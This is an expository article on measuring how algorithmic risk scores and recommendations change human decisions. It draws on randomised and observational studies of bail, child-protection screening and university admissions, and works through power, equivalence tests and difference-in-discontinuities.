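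Nor does a rise in agreement mean that decisions improved, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy.

### An average near zero

In Dane County, the opposite changes in the two groups of cases partly cancel in the overall cash bail rate but add up in the agreement rate. About 36% of all cases carried a recommendation for cash bail and 64% a recommendation for a signature bond, so

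change in cash bail = 0.36 × 8.3 − 0.64 × 3.4 = 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8 points,

change in agreement = 0.36 × 8.3 + 0.64 × 3.4 = 3.0 + 2.2 = 5.2 points.

These differ slightly from the 0.4 and 5.6 in the table because the two randomised groups happened to get slightly different mixes of recommendations. Giving both groups the same mix, as here, removes that chance difference.

Among the 948 cases with the printout, those where the tool recommended cash bail had about 28 more cash bail decisions than expected from cases with the same recommendation but no printout. Those where it recommended a signature bond had about 21 fewer. The overall cash bail rate reflects only the net increase of about seven decisions.

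The near-zero figure also depends partly on how often the tool recommended cash bail. If it had done so in half of all cases, and the judge had responded as before within each group, cash bail would have risen by about 2.4 points overall. The average effect could therefore differ between two counties whose judges respond identically. It could also change within a county that adjusts its formula to recommend cash bail more often, even if its judges respond to each recommendation as before.

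Researchers should therefore commit in advance to reporting effects by the advice given. One entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish their plans for randomised trials, does this for a child-protection tool. It lists each outcome twice, as an overall difference between the treatment and control groups and as a difference conditional on the child's underlying risk score. Committing in advance prevents researchers from trying many ways of dividing the cases and reporting whichever one produces an effect.

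Splitting the cases makes each estimate less precise, though, so a trial that does this has to be large. As a rule of thumb, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. To have that chance of detecting the 3.4-point fall in cash bail, Dane County would have needed about 3,000 cases in which the algorithm recommended a signature bond. Given the county's mix of recommendations, that means a trial of roughly 4,700 cases, two and a half times the number in the interim data.

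### Child protection in Northampton County

A trial of about that size, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months, took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated a risk score for children reported as possibly abused or neglected. Supervisors at the county agency decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial randomised whether they could see the score in addition to the standard case records. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, a report that advocates such tools, identifies the tool as the Northampton Decision Aid Tool and says the county uses it for hotline screening and quality assurance.

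Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and made little difference for those at lower risk. Baron and colleagues can report this pattern only because they know the scores even of children whose supervisors never saw the scores. They also found fewer later referrals for maltreatment, and no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

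The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. To see what a trial like this could detect, suppose the highest-risk group made up a tenth of all referrals, that the score was shown for half of this group, and that 20% of these children would enter foster care if it was not shown. The standard error of the effect on placements would then be about 3.7 points, so an estimate would have to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. These inputs are invented, but they show that a trial with thousands of referrals can still have few cases at the top of the scale, where the effect matters most.

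Decisions in Dane County seem to have moved in both directions, but in Northampton the changes were concentrated among the children at highest risk. An overall average would understate the effect for those children. If placements rose by 7 points in a tenth of cases and stayed the same in the rest, the average rise would be 0.7 points, which a trial of this size would be unlikely to distinguish from zero.

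The fall in later referrals is encouraging, but referrals are reports of suspected maltreatment, and their number depends partly on who has contact with the child. A child who moves into foster care lives among different adults, who may be more or less likely to contact the hotline. This problem doesn't affect the results on placements and services, because those are the agency's own actions.

### Which part of the advice did the work

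The provision effect covers the whole printout, so the Dane County trial can't show whether the scores, the recommendation or the list of factors behind them changed the judge's decisions. One judge might read only the recommendation and give it some weight, another might read only the scores, and a third might read only the list of factors and notice a conviction that is easy to miss in the file. The scores depend on the listed factors, and the recommendation depends mainly on the scores. All three judges could therefore become harsher where the tool recommends cash bail and more lenient where it recommends a signature bond, and the trial's results could look the same for each of them.

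Splitting the cases by recommendation doesn't help with this. It shows in which cases the printout changed decisions, but the cases where the tool recommended cash bail also have higher scores and longer criminal records.

Showing a score may also affect decisions regardless of its value, perhaps by prompting the supervisor to reread the whole file. The Northampton results are some evidence against this, because rereading might have been expected to change decisions about lower-risk children too. But a second reading will find the most in files that contain the most relevant information, and those are likely to be the files of the highest-risk children. The same pattern could therefore arise even if supervisors ignored the score's value.

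*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence, drawn from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extremely high or low ones, which suggests that a score's value matters, not just its presence. But they were also unlikely to change a decision to match the score. They explained the mismatch by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and took no account of context. What people discuss in a meeting may not be what changes their decisions, so the transcripts can suggest a mechanism for a trial's results but can't confirm it.

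Researchers can also measure attention directly. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry includes counting the characters that staff type about each referral and about the family's history, and timing each decision where the timestamps are reliable. If staff wrote more about every case that came with a score, even a middling one, that would suggest that the presence of a score has an effect. It wouldn't show that the extra attention caused the changes in decisions.

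A trial with four conditions could separate the effects of the parts. The judge would receive the ordinary file, the file with the list of factors, the file with the list and the scores, or the file with the list, the scores and the recommendation. Each condition adds one part to the previous one, so comparing neighbouring conditions shows the effect of adding that part when the earlier ones are already there. However, if the three parts contributed equally to the 5.6-point rise in agreement, each would add about 1.9 points, and detecting an effect that small with 80% probability would take nearly 9,000 cases in each condition.

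## Randomising which of two scores is shown

To test whether a score's value affects decisions, a researcher needs comparable files that carry different scores. Withholding the score from some files doesn't provide this, because the official sees either the tool's own score or nothing. The direct method would be to lower the scores of randomly chosen applicants. In a live admissions cycle that would be unethical, because officers would judge some people on numbers the office knew to be too low.

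Researchers can do this in an exercise. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with deliberately wrong scores, some too harsh and some too lenient. But an exercise lacks the workload and consequences of a real decision, and Lee and colleagues wanted to study real decisions.

### Two defensible scores for one applicant

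Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In data on reoffending, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a competing model that gave 17% of people a conflicting prediction. The causes can be trivial. *Data as a Lever* (2025) points to choices developers make when preparing the training data. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that a patient's prediction may depend on a random seed, the number that starts a program's random draws.

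*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats this as a serious concern in fields such as law and medicine, where a person typically faces a single high-stakes decision. If admissions officers follow whichever score they see, who gets in depends on an arbitrary choice between models. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether this happens, and they could test it ethically because the models disagreed.

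Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university during the regular admissions cycle of 2021–22. They built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same information from the application form, including grades, courses, activities, essays and demographic details, but no SAT scores or letters of recommendation. The models differed only in their training data. Model 1 was trained on applicants from the 2020–21 cycle, and Model 2 was trained on applicants from both that cycle and 2019–20. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from 2020–21, Model 1 would rank the admitted one higher 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 87.8% of the time.

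The software sorted applicants into ten groups of roughly equal size, called deciles, and showed officers a number from 1 to 10 instead of the predicted probability, with 10 for the highest predicted chance of admission. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, had argued for this kind of coarse display. They pointed out that a 90% admission rate in a pool doesn't mean each applicant has a 90% chance, since nine in ten may be certain to get in and the tenth certain not to.

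The two models put 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%, in different deciles, though 6,375 of these differed by only one decile. The researchers computed both scores for every applicant before anyone read the files, then chose which one to display at random with equal probability. Officers saw only that score and did not know which model had produced it.

Lee and colleagues defend the randomisation on two ethical grounds. Neither model was clearly preferable, because Model 2 had done slightly better in testing but relied partly on older data that might have been outdated. And no applicant could be admitted or eliminated on the score alone. The defence seems reasonable, because without the experiment the office might have picked one model for everybody, and about half of the applicants on whom the models disagreed would have had their lower score shown anyway. A critic could reply that the office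 might instead have averaged the two scores, giving each applicant a less arbitrary one.

### From the coin flip to an estimate

The coin flip determines which model's score the officer sees, but whether that score is the higher or the lower of the two depends on the applicant. If Model 1 puts an applicant in decile 8 and Model 2 puts them in decile 5, the officer sees the higher score when the coin selects Model 1. For an applicant whose scores are reversed, the officer sees the lower score when the coin selects Model 1.

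Let S₁ and S₂ be an applicant's two scores, M the model whose score the officer sees, and D the decision. Both scores exist before the coin flip and don't depend on it, so a researcher can split the applicants by their scores without spoiling the randomisation, just as one can split bail cases by the stored recommendation. Where Model 1 gave the higher score, the effect of showing the higher rather than the lower one is

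E[D | M = 1, S₁ > S₂] − E[D | M = 2, S₁ > S₂].

Where Model 2 gave the higher score, it is

E[D | M = 2, S₁ < S₂] − E[D | M = 1, S₁ < S₂].

The 5,240 applicants with two equal scores drop out, because their officers saw the same number whichever way the coin fell.

| Group | Applicants | Admission rate, higher score shown | Admission rate, lower score shown | Effect, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
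| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 | 0.48 |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 | 0.46 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.42 | 0.33 |

The last row averages the other two, weighting each by its share of the disagreements:

0.501 × 0.29 + 0.499 × 0.56 = 0.42.

The two groups contain different people, so the standard errors combine as

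√[(0.501 × 0.48)² + (0.499 × 0.46)²] = 0.33.

The estimated algorithmic sensitivity is 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.33, and is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude from this estimate that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

Comparing applicants whose officers saw Model 1's score with those whose officers saw Model 2's would have missed even a strong response to scores. Each model gave the higher score in about half of the disagreements, so the two opposite effects would have nearly cancelled. Separating applicants by which model scored them higher would also matter if the coin were unfair. If it picked Model 1 70% of the time, the applicants whose officers saw the higher score would mostly be those Model 1 scored higher, and they might differ from the others in ways that affect admission.

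The applicants whose two scores were equal provide a check on the randomisation. Their officers saw the same score whichever model the coin selected, so their admission rates under the two models should differ only by chance. The difference was 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.79.

### Scores can predict admission without influencing it

Admission rates in the experiment rose with each displayed decile. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, a rougher comparison based on the published figures shows that about 9% of those with a 9 or 10 from at least one model were admitted, compared with about 2.5% of the rest. This gap overstates the influence of the displayed score. For the same kind of applicant, showing a score that was on average about two deciles higher raised admissions by only 0.4 percentage points.

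Scores can track decisions without influencing them, as with the recommendations hidden from the Dane County judge. The rising admission rates therefore don't establish that the scores were "consequential inputs into the admissions process", as Lee and colleagues say they do.

The earlier paper by Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims shows this. They trained a model on 80% of the 13,248 applications from the 2019–20 cycle and used it to sort the other 2,650 into ten pools. The correlation between the pools' predicted and actual admission rates was 0.998. The model can't have influenced any of those decisions, because the researchers trained it on that cycle's results.

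### Reading a null result when few applicants get in

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, stresses that a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect. The 95% interval for the admissions estimate is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.2 to +1.1 points. Lee and colleagues say that this rules out effects larger than roughly one point in either direction. The interval also excludes negative effects larger than about a quarter of a point.

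Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when the officer saw the lower score, so a rise of 1.1 percentage points would increase an applicant's chance by about 27%. It would also mean that around 75 of the 7,150 or so applicants whose officers saw the higher score were admitted because of it, at a university that admitted about 1,060 people from the whole pool. The experiment therefore rules out heavy dependence on the score, but not an effect that an applicant might care a lot about.

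To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher should name the smallest effect that would matter, ideally before seeing the data, and then test whether the true effect is smaller. The usual procedure is an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the negligible range. It uses 90% because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. Here the 90% interval runs from −0.1 to just under +1.0, so the result barely passes if the university regards anything below 1 point as negligible, and fails if the limit is half a point. Fitzgerald (2025), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, found that between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind the average null claim in economics failed even lenient equivalence tests.

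Another way to judge the experiment is by the smallest effect it could reliably detect, which by the usual rule of thumb is 2.8 standard errors. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who run randomised trials, gives a formula in which this multiplier is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, the estimate will exceed it 80% of the time. The standard error here is 0.33 points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 0.9 points, or nearly a quarter of the admission rate under the lower score.

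Researchers can estimate this figure before a study begins, because the spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average. If a share p of applicants get in, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)]. With N applicants split evenly between two conditions,

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √[p(1 − p)] × 2/√N.

The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* simplifies this to 2.8/√N for outcomes with an average between 30% and 70%, where the standard deviation is close to 0.5. At an admission rate of 4.2%, the standard deviation is only 0.2, so the figure for 14,305 applicants is 0.9 percentage points, rather than the 2.3 the shortcut would give.

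A low admission rate thus makes the estimate more precise in percentage points. Dividing the formula by p shows that it does the opposite for relative effects:

smallest detectable relative effect = 2.8 × √[(1 − p)/p] × 2/√N.

An experiment with 14,305 applicants has an 80% chance of detecting a relative change in the admission rate of about 5% if half of them get in, 22% if 4.2% do, and 47% if 1% do. A selective university therefore needs a very large experiment to detect a modest relative change. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4.0% to 4.4%, Lee and colleagues would have needed about 79,000 applicants on whom the models disagreed, which would take more than five admissions cycles of this size at the observed rate of disagreement.

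The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* explains that researchers can legitimately calculate the smallest detectable effect after a study has finished, but should not calculate the study's power as if the estimated effect were the true one. The second calculation would give a power of about 25% here. Gelman (2018), in *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size*, objects that the estimated effect is noisy, so a power figure based on it can be badly wrong. The figure also adds nothing to the p-value, because any study with a p-value of 0.21 would get about the same power, whatever its size.

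### Larger disagreements

If officers rely on the score, replacing a 3 with an 8 should affect them more than replacing a 3 with a 4. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for each gap from one to six deciles and each direction of disagreement, giving twelve estimates. The table below also combines the two directions.

| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Effect where Model 1 was higher | Effect where Model 2 was higher | Combined effect (standard error) |
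|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 (0.7) |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 (1.1) |
| 5 deciles | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 deciles | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 (2.1) |

The signs in the third column are the reverse of those Lee and colleagues published, because their table subtracts the wrong way round in these six rows. The admission rates printed beside the effects show the error. With the published signs, the average effect across the six rows would be negative, which contradicts the overall figure of +0.29.

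The correction matters most for a gap of three deciles where Model 1 gave the higher score. The admission rate was 5.31% (about 28 of 527 applicants) when officers saw the higher score and 1.57% (about 9 of 572) when they saw the lower one. This is a positive effect of 3.7 percentage points, but Lee and colleagues discuss it as a negative effect, which would suggest that officers reacted against the score.

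Three of the twelve estimates are significant at the 5% level: the positive effect at a gap of three, the +3.7 at a gap of four, and the −4.7 at a gap of five. Some of these may be luck, because twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result even if the score had no effect on anyone. To correct for this, the Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.42%. Only the effect at a gap of three, with a p-value of 0.1%, is below that threshold.

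This still doesn't show that officers follow the score when the models disagree by three deciles. Officers saw only one score, so they couldn't know how large the gap was. The effects don't grow with the gap either. A straight line fitted to the combined estimates rises by less than 0.1 points per decile, with a standard error of about 0.25. The 3.7-point estimate is also probably too large, because of the winner's curse: in a group this small, only estimates beyond about 2.2 points can reach significance.

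Lee and colleagues regard the significant results as unlikely to reflect any coherent mechanism. That may be right, but chance is an unlikely explanation for all twelve estimates together. If the true effects were zero, dividing each estimate by its standard error and squaring the result would give about 1 on average, so the twelve squares should add up to about 12. They add up to about 37, which would happen by chance roughly once in 4,000 experiments. Without the estimates for gaps of five and six deciles, which each rest on very few admissions, the figure is about once in 1,200.

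Higher scores may have made officers more favourable to some applicants and less favourable to others, so that the effects largely cancelled out. The data or the table may also contain an error beyond the reversed signs. Analysing the original records by exact pair of scores, such as 7 and 10, would help to settle this, as would repeating the experiment in another cycle. For now, the results are better evidence that the average effect was small than that the choice of score changed no decisions.

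### Ignoring the score or using it cautiously

A small average effect could mean that officers ignored the scores, or that they used them but gave little weight to modest differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these. They suspect that the setting helped keep the effect small, because experienced officers had essays and letters to read, and the office presented the score as a rough signal for directing attention. But they didn't vary any of these features, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

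If officers ignored small differences but responded to large ones, the effect should appear at the larger gaps. It doesn't appear there consistently, although only about 1,800 applicants had a gap of four deciles or more, and the standard error for that group is about 0.8 points. Records of whether officers opened or mentioned the score would be more direct evidence.

If the office also uses the scores to decide which applications to read first, the estimate includes any effect of being read early, even if the officer ignores the score when judging the file.

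### Applicants in the middle of the range

The models disagreed most about applicants in the middle deciles, few of whom had much chance of admission. A higher score can't do much for applicants the officers would reject under almost any circumstances, so a near-zero average effect may partly reflect who was in the comparison. The estimate also leaves out the 27% of applicants whose two scores were equal, and they accounted for about 44% of all admissions.

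Lee and colleagues respond with a separate analysis of 3,561 applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different score from the other. They report an average effect of −0.5 points and say that the null result holds where sensitivity would be easiest to detect. The table from which they take this average has the same reversed signs, so the corrected average is about +0.5 points.

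This analysis is less reassuring than they suggest. Combining their subgroup results gives a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% interval from roughly −1.4 to +2.4. About 9% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the data again don't exclude a relative rise of a quarter. These applicants have more to gain from a higher score, but there are too few of them to give a more precise answer than the full sample does.

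### A fixed number of places

The assumption of no interference may fail when places are limited, because a score that helps one applicant get in can keep another out. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, prove that if a college always fills a fixed number of places, its decision on an existing applicant must sometimes change when someone new joins the pool.

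Suppose 100 applicants compete for ten places, officers see the higher score for half of them, and six of the ten places go to that half. The admission rates are 12% and 8%, so the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. But if officers saw the higher score for everyone, they would still admit ten people. The estimate therefore measures an advantage over rivals, not the effect of raising every applicant's score. Limited places don't obviously explain a near-zero result, because if higher scores helped some applicants win places at the expense of others, the two groups' admission rates would still differ.

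### Different training cohorts

Model 2 was also trained on an older group of applicants, so some of its disagreements with Model 1 reflect changes between years as well as chance differences in which applicants were in the training data. On average, Model 2 rated underrepresented minority applicants 0.48 deciles higher than Model 1 did, and first-generation applicants 0.51 deciles higher. Lee and colleagues attribute these differences to changes in admission patterns between the two years.

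The coin flip keeps the comparison fair regardless of why the models disagree, but the reason for the disagreement affects how to interpret the result. A difference between two years of admissions may carry some information, so an officer might be right to respond to it. Lee and colleagues accept that their estimate doesn't isolate sensitivity to sampling noise, but argue that a university that retrains its model each year faces the same mixture of noise and real differences between years. They suggest that future studies train several models on random subsets of the same data.

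The estimated effect of a higher score was not significant in any of eight overlapping demographic groups. For underrepresented minority applicants, however, the estimate was +1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is compatible with effects ranging from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 4.0.

### Where models disagree too rarely

The experiment depends on variation between the two scores, so it works only if similarly accurate models disagree about enough people, even though agreement is good for the people scored. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cautions that even when many such models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that arbitrariness is far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) investigates when models trained on independent samples approximately agree on most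 cases.

A tool that sorts people into three bands will also produce fewer disagreements than the same tool with ten, because many small differences will fall within a band. If the two admissions models had given different scores to 10% of applicants instead of 73%, with the same admission rate, the smallest reliably detectable effect would have been about 2.5 percentage points, more than half the admission rate.

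## Finding the effect in records when nothing was randomised

An algorithm computes its score from recorded facts, so two cases with the same facts get the same score. A researcher may want to know how a judge would have treated the same arrestee with a lower score, but a court's ordinary records contain no one with the same facts and a lower score. Anyone with a lower score has a shorter criminal history, a less serious charge or some other difference that may have influenced the judge directly.

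The missing condition is called overlap. Let X stand for the recorded facts of a case, and let R be 1 if the tool recommends release and 0 if it doesn't. To compare like with like, a researcher needs cases with the same facts under both values of R:

0 < P(R = 1 | X = x) < 1.

When a fixed rule turns facts into recommendations, this probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. In the comparison

E[D | R = 1, X = x] − E[D | R = 0, X = x],

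one of the two averages then has no cases behind it, and ten more years of records would add none. Regression software will still produce an answer, by extending the pattern among high-risk cases to facts that only low-risk cases have, but the answer depends on the shape of the curve the researcher chose. Matching on only some of the facts doesn't help either, because the scores will then differ on account of the facts left out.

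*Mind the Gap* shows that the lack of overlap can be limited to one part of the problem. Officials who receive the same recommendation often decide differently, so the records may contain both decisions for similar people, and a researcher may be able to study the effects of those decisions. The records lack overlap for how decisions respond to recommendations, which a researcher must know to estimate the effect of advice.

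The advice therefore has to vary for some reason other than the facts of the case. Researchers have used several such reasons, and each requires its own assumption.

| Source of variation | Key assumption | A check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule change that affects only some cases | Without the change, decisions on affected and unaffected cases would have moved in parallel | Compare the two groups' trends before the change | The groups were already drifting apart |
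| A cut-off in the score | Cases just above and just below it differ only in their advice | Compare their other characteristics | Another characteristic jumps at the cut-off |
| The rollout of a new tool | Nothing else changed decisions at the same time | Look at earlier trends and at cases the tool doesn't cover | Decisions shift before the launch, or in the uncovered cases too |
| An error in the displayed score | Among cases with the same correct score, the error is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision | Compare the files of affected and unaffected cases | Affected cases have distinctive histories |
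| A technical limit on who sees the score | Groups with and without access would otherwise decide alike, or differ by a constant amount | Compare their decisions before the tool existed | The gap between them was already changing |

### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky had risk scores before they had recommendations, so the state offers a rare chance to estimate the recommendation effect. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions there from March 2011 to June 2013. A pretrial officer answered twelve yes-or-no questions about each arrestee and added up the points, for a total between 0 and 24. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer then described the case by phone to a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points.

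From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override this by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". High-risk cases had no recommendation before or after that date, and the formula for the points did not change. Before the law, judges granted "lenient bail", Albright's term for a decision that requires no money, in 32% of all cases. The new recommendation covered 90% of cases.

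If we only compared low- and moderate-risk cases before and after the law, we would attribute to the recommendation the effects of anything else that changed over the same months. Difference-in-differences uses high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened anyway. In the table below, the 31% comes from Albright and the other rates are illustrative, but together they give the same result as her regression.

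| Lenient bail | Before June 2011 | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate risk | 31% | 48% | +17 |
| High risk | 16% | 17% | +1 |
| Difference | 15 points | 31 points | +16 |

Without the recommendation, the lenient rate for low- and moderate-risk cases would have risen from 31% to 32%, assuming it followed the same trend as the rate for high-risk cases. It rose to 48%, so the estimated effect is 16 points, or about 50% of the initial 31% rate. Albright's estimates range from 16.0 to 17.2 points depending on which characteristics she controls for, with standard errors of about 2 points.

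The assumption of parallel trends seems plausible here, though the usual check on it is weak. Albright finds no sign that the two groups were drifting apart before the law, but Kentucky had revised the formula on 18 March 2011. That leaves her less than three months of comparable earlier data, in which a slow drift would be hard to detect. It is more convincing that the change was abrupt and that lenient bail hardly changed for high-risk cases. Because the high-risk group barely moved, it implies almost no change in either percentage points or proportions, so it matters less on which scale the trends should be parallel.

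High-risk cases are a valid comparison only if the law did not change decisions on them. Once most cases came with a recommendation for leniency, a judge might have taken the absence of one as a warning and become harsher, which would make the estimated effect too large. The stable rate for high-risk cases is some evidence against this too.

A rule change often brings other changes with it. Kentucky's law was about 150 pages long, and one provision told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so the mix of people who reached a judge could have changed on the same day. Albright excludes the offences that provision covered. A fix like this isn't always available. She describes a study by Hausman of American immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations. The risk predictions changed at the same time,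 so nobody can separate the two effects.

Kentucky has a milder version of that problem. Before the law, officers and judges could skip the risk level during the call, and afterwards they had to consider it, so for some cases the 16 points include the effect of hearing the level at all. To find cases where this would hardly matter, Albright looks at people arrested for misdemeanours who had zero risk points. They make up 7% of the data, and a judge can see that they are low risk without an algorithm. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from a base of 66%. This supports a separate effect of the recommendation, provided that an official "low risk" label adds nothing to what a judge can already see.

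### The cut-off between moderate and high risk

A second way to deal with missing overlap is to compare cases on either side of a cut-off. After June 2011, an arrestee with 13 points had a recommendation for lenient bail and an arrestee with 14 did not. If the two were alike in every other way, the jump in lenient bail at the cut-off would be the effect of the recommendation. Regression discontinuity estimates this jump by fitting a curve to the decisions on each side and measuring the gap between the curves at the cut-off. In Kentucky the gap was 12.7 percentage points.

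That figure is too large, because two other things change between 13 and 14 points. The judge hears "high risk" instead of "moderate risk", and the share of arrestees with an earlier felony conviction rises from about 40% to about 60%. An earlier felony conviction adds one point, so someone with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) has 13 points without such a conviction and 14 with it.

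Both complications also existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the gap before the law from the gap after it, a method called difference-in-discontinuities. She does the same at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
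| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Let R now stand for the effect of the recommendation, L for the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F for the effect of the difference in felony convictions. If judges always heard the level, then

gap after = R + L + F = 12.7,

gap before = L + F = 6.5,

and R is 6.2 points. About 16% of people with 14 points received lenient bail, so Albright describes this as an increase of about 40%.

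The second cut-off shows how far to correct for judges who didn't hear the level before the law. Suppose they used it in a share w of cases. Then the gap between low and moderate risk should have been w times as large before the law as after it, which gives w = 7.9/9.9, or about 80%. Returning to the higher cut-off, the earlier gap becomes wL + F, and subtracting it from the later one leaves

6.2 = R + (1 − w)L = R + 0.2L.

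A higher risk level and a felony conviction should both make a judge stricter, so neither L nor F should be negative. L therefore can't exceed 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, and R must lie between 4.6 points (6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1) and 6.2 points. This makes R roughly 30% to 40% of the 16%.

The correction for earlier use therefore lowers the estimate for marginal cases, those near the cut-off, from 40% to a range of 30–40%. Albright can't calculate a similar range for the 50% figure, which covers all low- and moderate-risk cases, because there is no cut-off at which to measure the effect of hearing a risk level compared with hearing none. Her estimate for marginal cases has also fallen over time, from 50% in a March 2024 draft (Albright, 2024) to 40% in an intermediate version and 30–40% in her current summary. The summary attributes the effect to a change in the consequences of certain decisions for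 the judge.

The range allows for uncertainty about L but not for sampling error, and it relies heavily on the 80%. For any value of w, the lower limit is

6.2 − 6.5 × (1 − w)/w.

This lower limit falls to 1.9 points if judges had used the level in 60% of cases, and to zero if they had used it in about 51%. The 80% share would be too high if other characteristics also jumped at the lower cut-off. For instance, if they accounted for 4 points of both gaps there, the share would be 3.9/5.9, or 66%, and the lower limit would be 2.9 points. The calculation also assumes that judges who had ignored the level respond to it as other judges do, and that judges had used it equally often at both cut-offs.

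A separate result suggests that the effect on marginal cases could be larger. When Albright applies difference-in-differences only to people with a score of exactly 13, lenient bail rises by 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18%, an increase of more than half. These people are the closest to the cut-off, yet the other method gives 6.2 percentage points. The two results probably differ because of how the gap before the law is measured. About 18% of people who scored 13 received lenient bail then, compared with about 16% of those who scored 14, and this 2-point gap is much smaller than the 6.5 points in the table. Nobody scores 13.5, so the other method has to extend trends from scores further away, using under three months of data. The relative increase also depends on the base. Measured against 18%, the range of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points is an increase of 26% to 34%.

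A cut-off also fails if the people who compute the score can move cases across it. Kentucky's officers filled in the checklist themselves, and after June 2011 they knew that a 14th point would deprive the arrestee of a recommendation. Subtracting the earlier gap wouldn't correct for manipulation that began with the law. Such manipulation would produce unusually many cases at 13 points and too few at 14, but only after the law.

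Despite these large effects on bail decisions, a brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that Kentucky's reform and a similar one in Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Many people spared money bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway, so the reform changed the decision in their cases but not whether they were in jail. The brief may also cover different cases and years from the analysis that found the large effects.

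### The arrival of a tool in Allegheny County

Kentucky's law left one group of cases without a recommendation, but no such group exists when an office introduces a tool for every case at once. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a score from 1 to 20 for all reports of child neglect and abuse. Workers on the county's hotline use the score when deciding whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending it for investigation.

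The simplest approach, called interrupted time series, is to follow decisions over time and look for a break at the tool's launch. An evaluation commissioned by Allegheny County (2019) used it among other techniques. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports such a break for the cases with the highest predicted risk of removal from home. Workers screened in 58% of these cases for investigation before the launch and 71% afterwards. The overall rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. The 13-point rise is an effect of the tool only if nothing else changed for those cases in the same month. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no change in policy or in the types of calls, and a gradual cause is unlikely because the break was sharp.

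Comparing two groups that both received the tool requires a weaker assumption, but it answers a different question. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used 79,725 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were about 11 points more likely to be screened in than those involving White children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 0.7. This is the difference between the tool's effects on the two groups:

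−3.3 = (effect for Black children) − (effect for White children).

The same number would result if the investigation rate fell by 3.3 points for Black children or rose by 3.3 points for White children. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data suggest that the rate fell a little for Black children and rose a little for White children.

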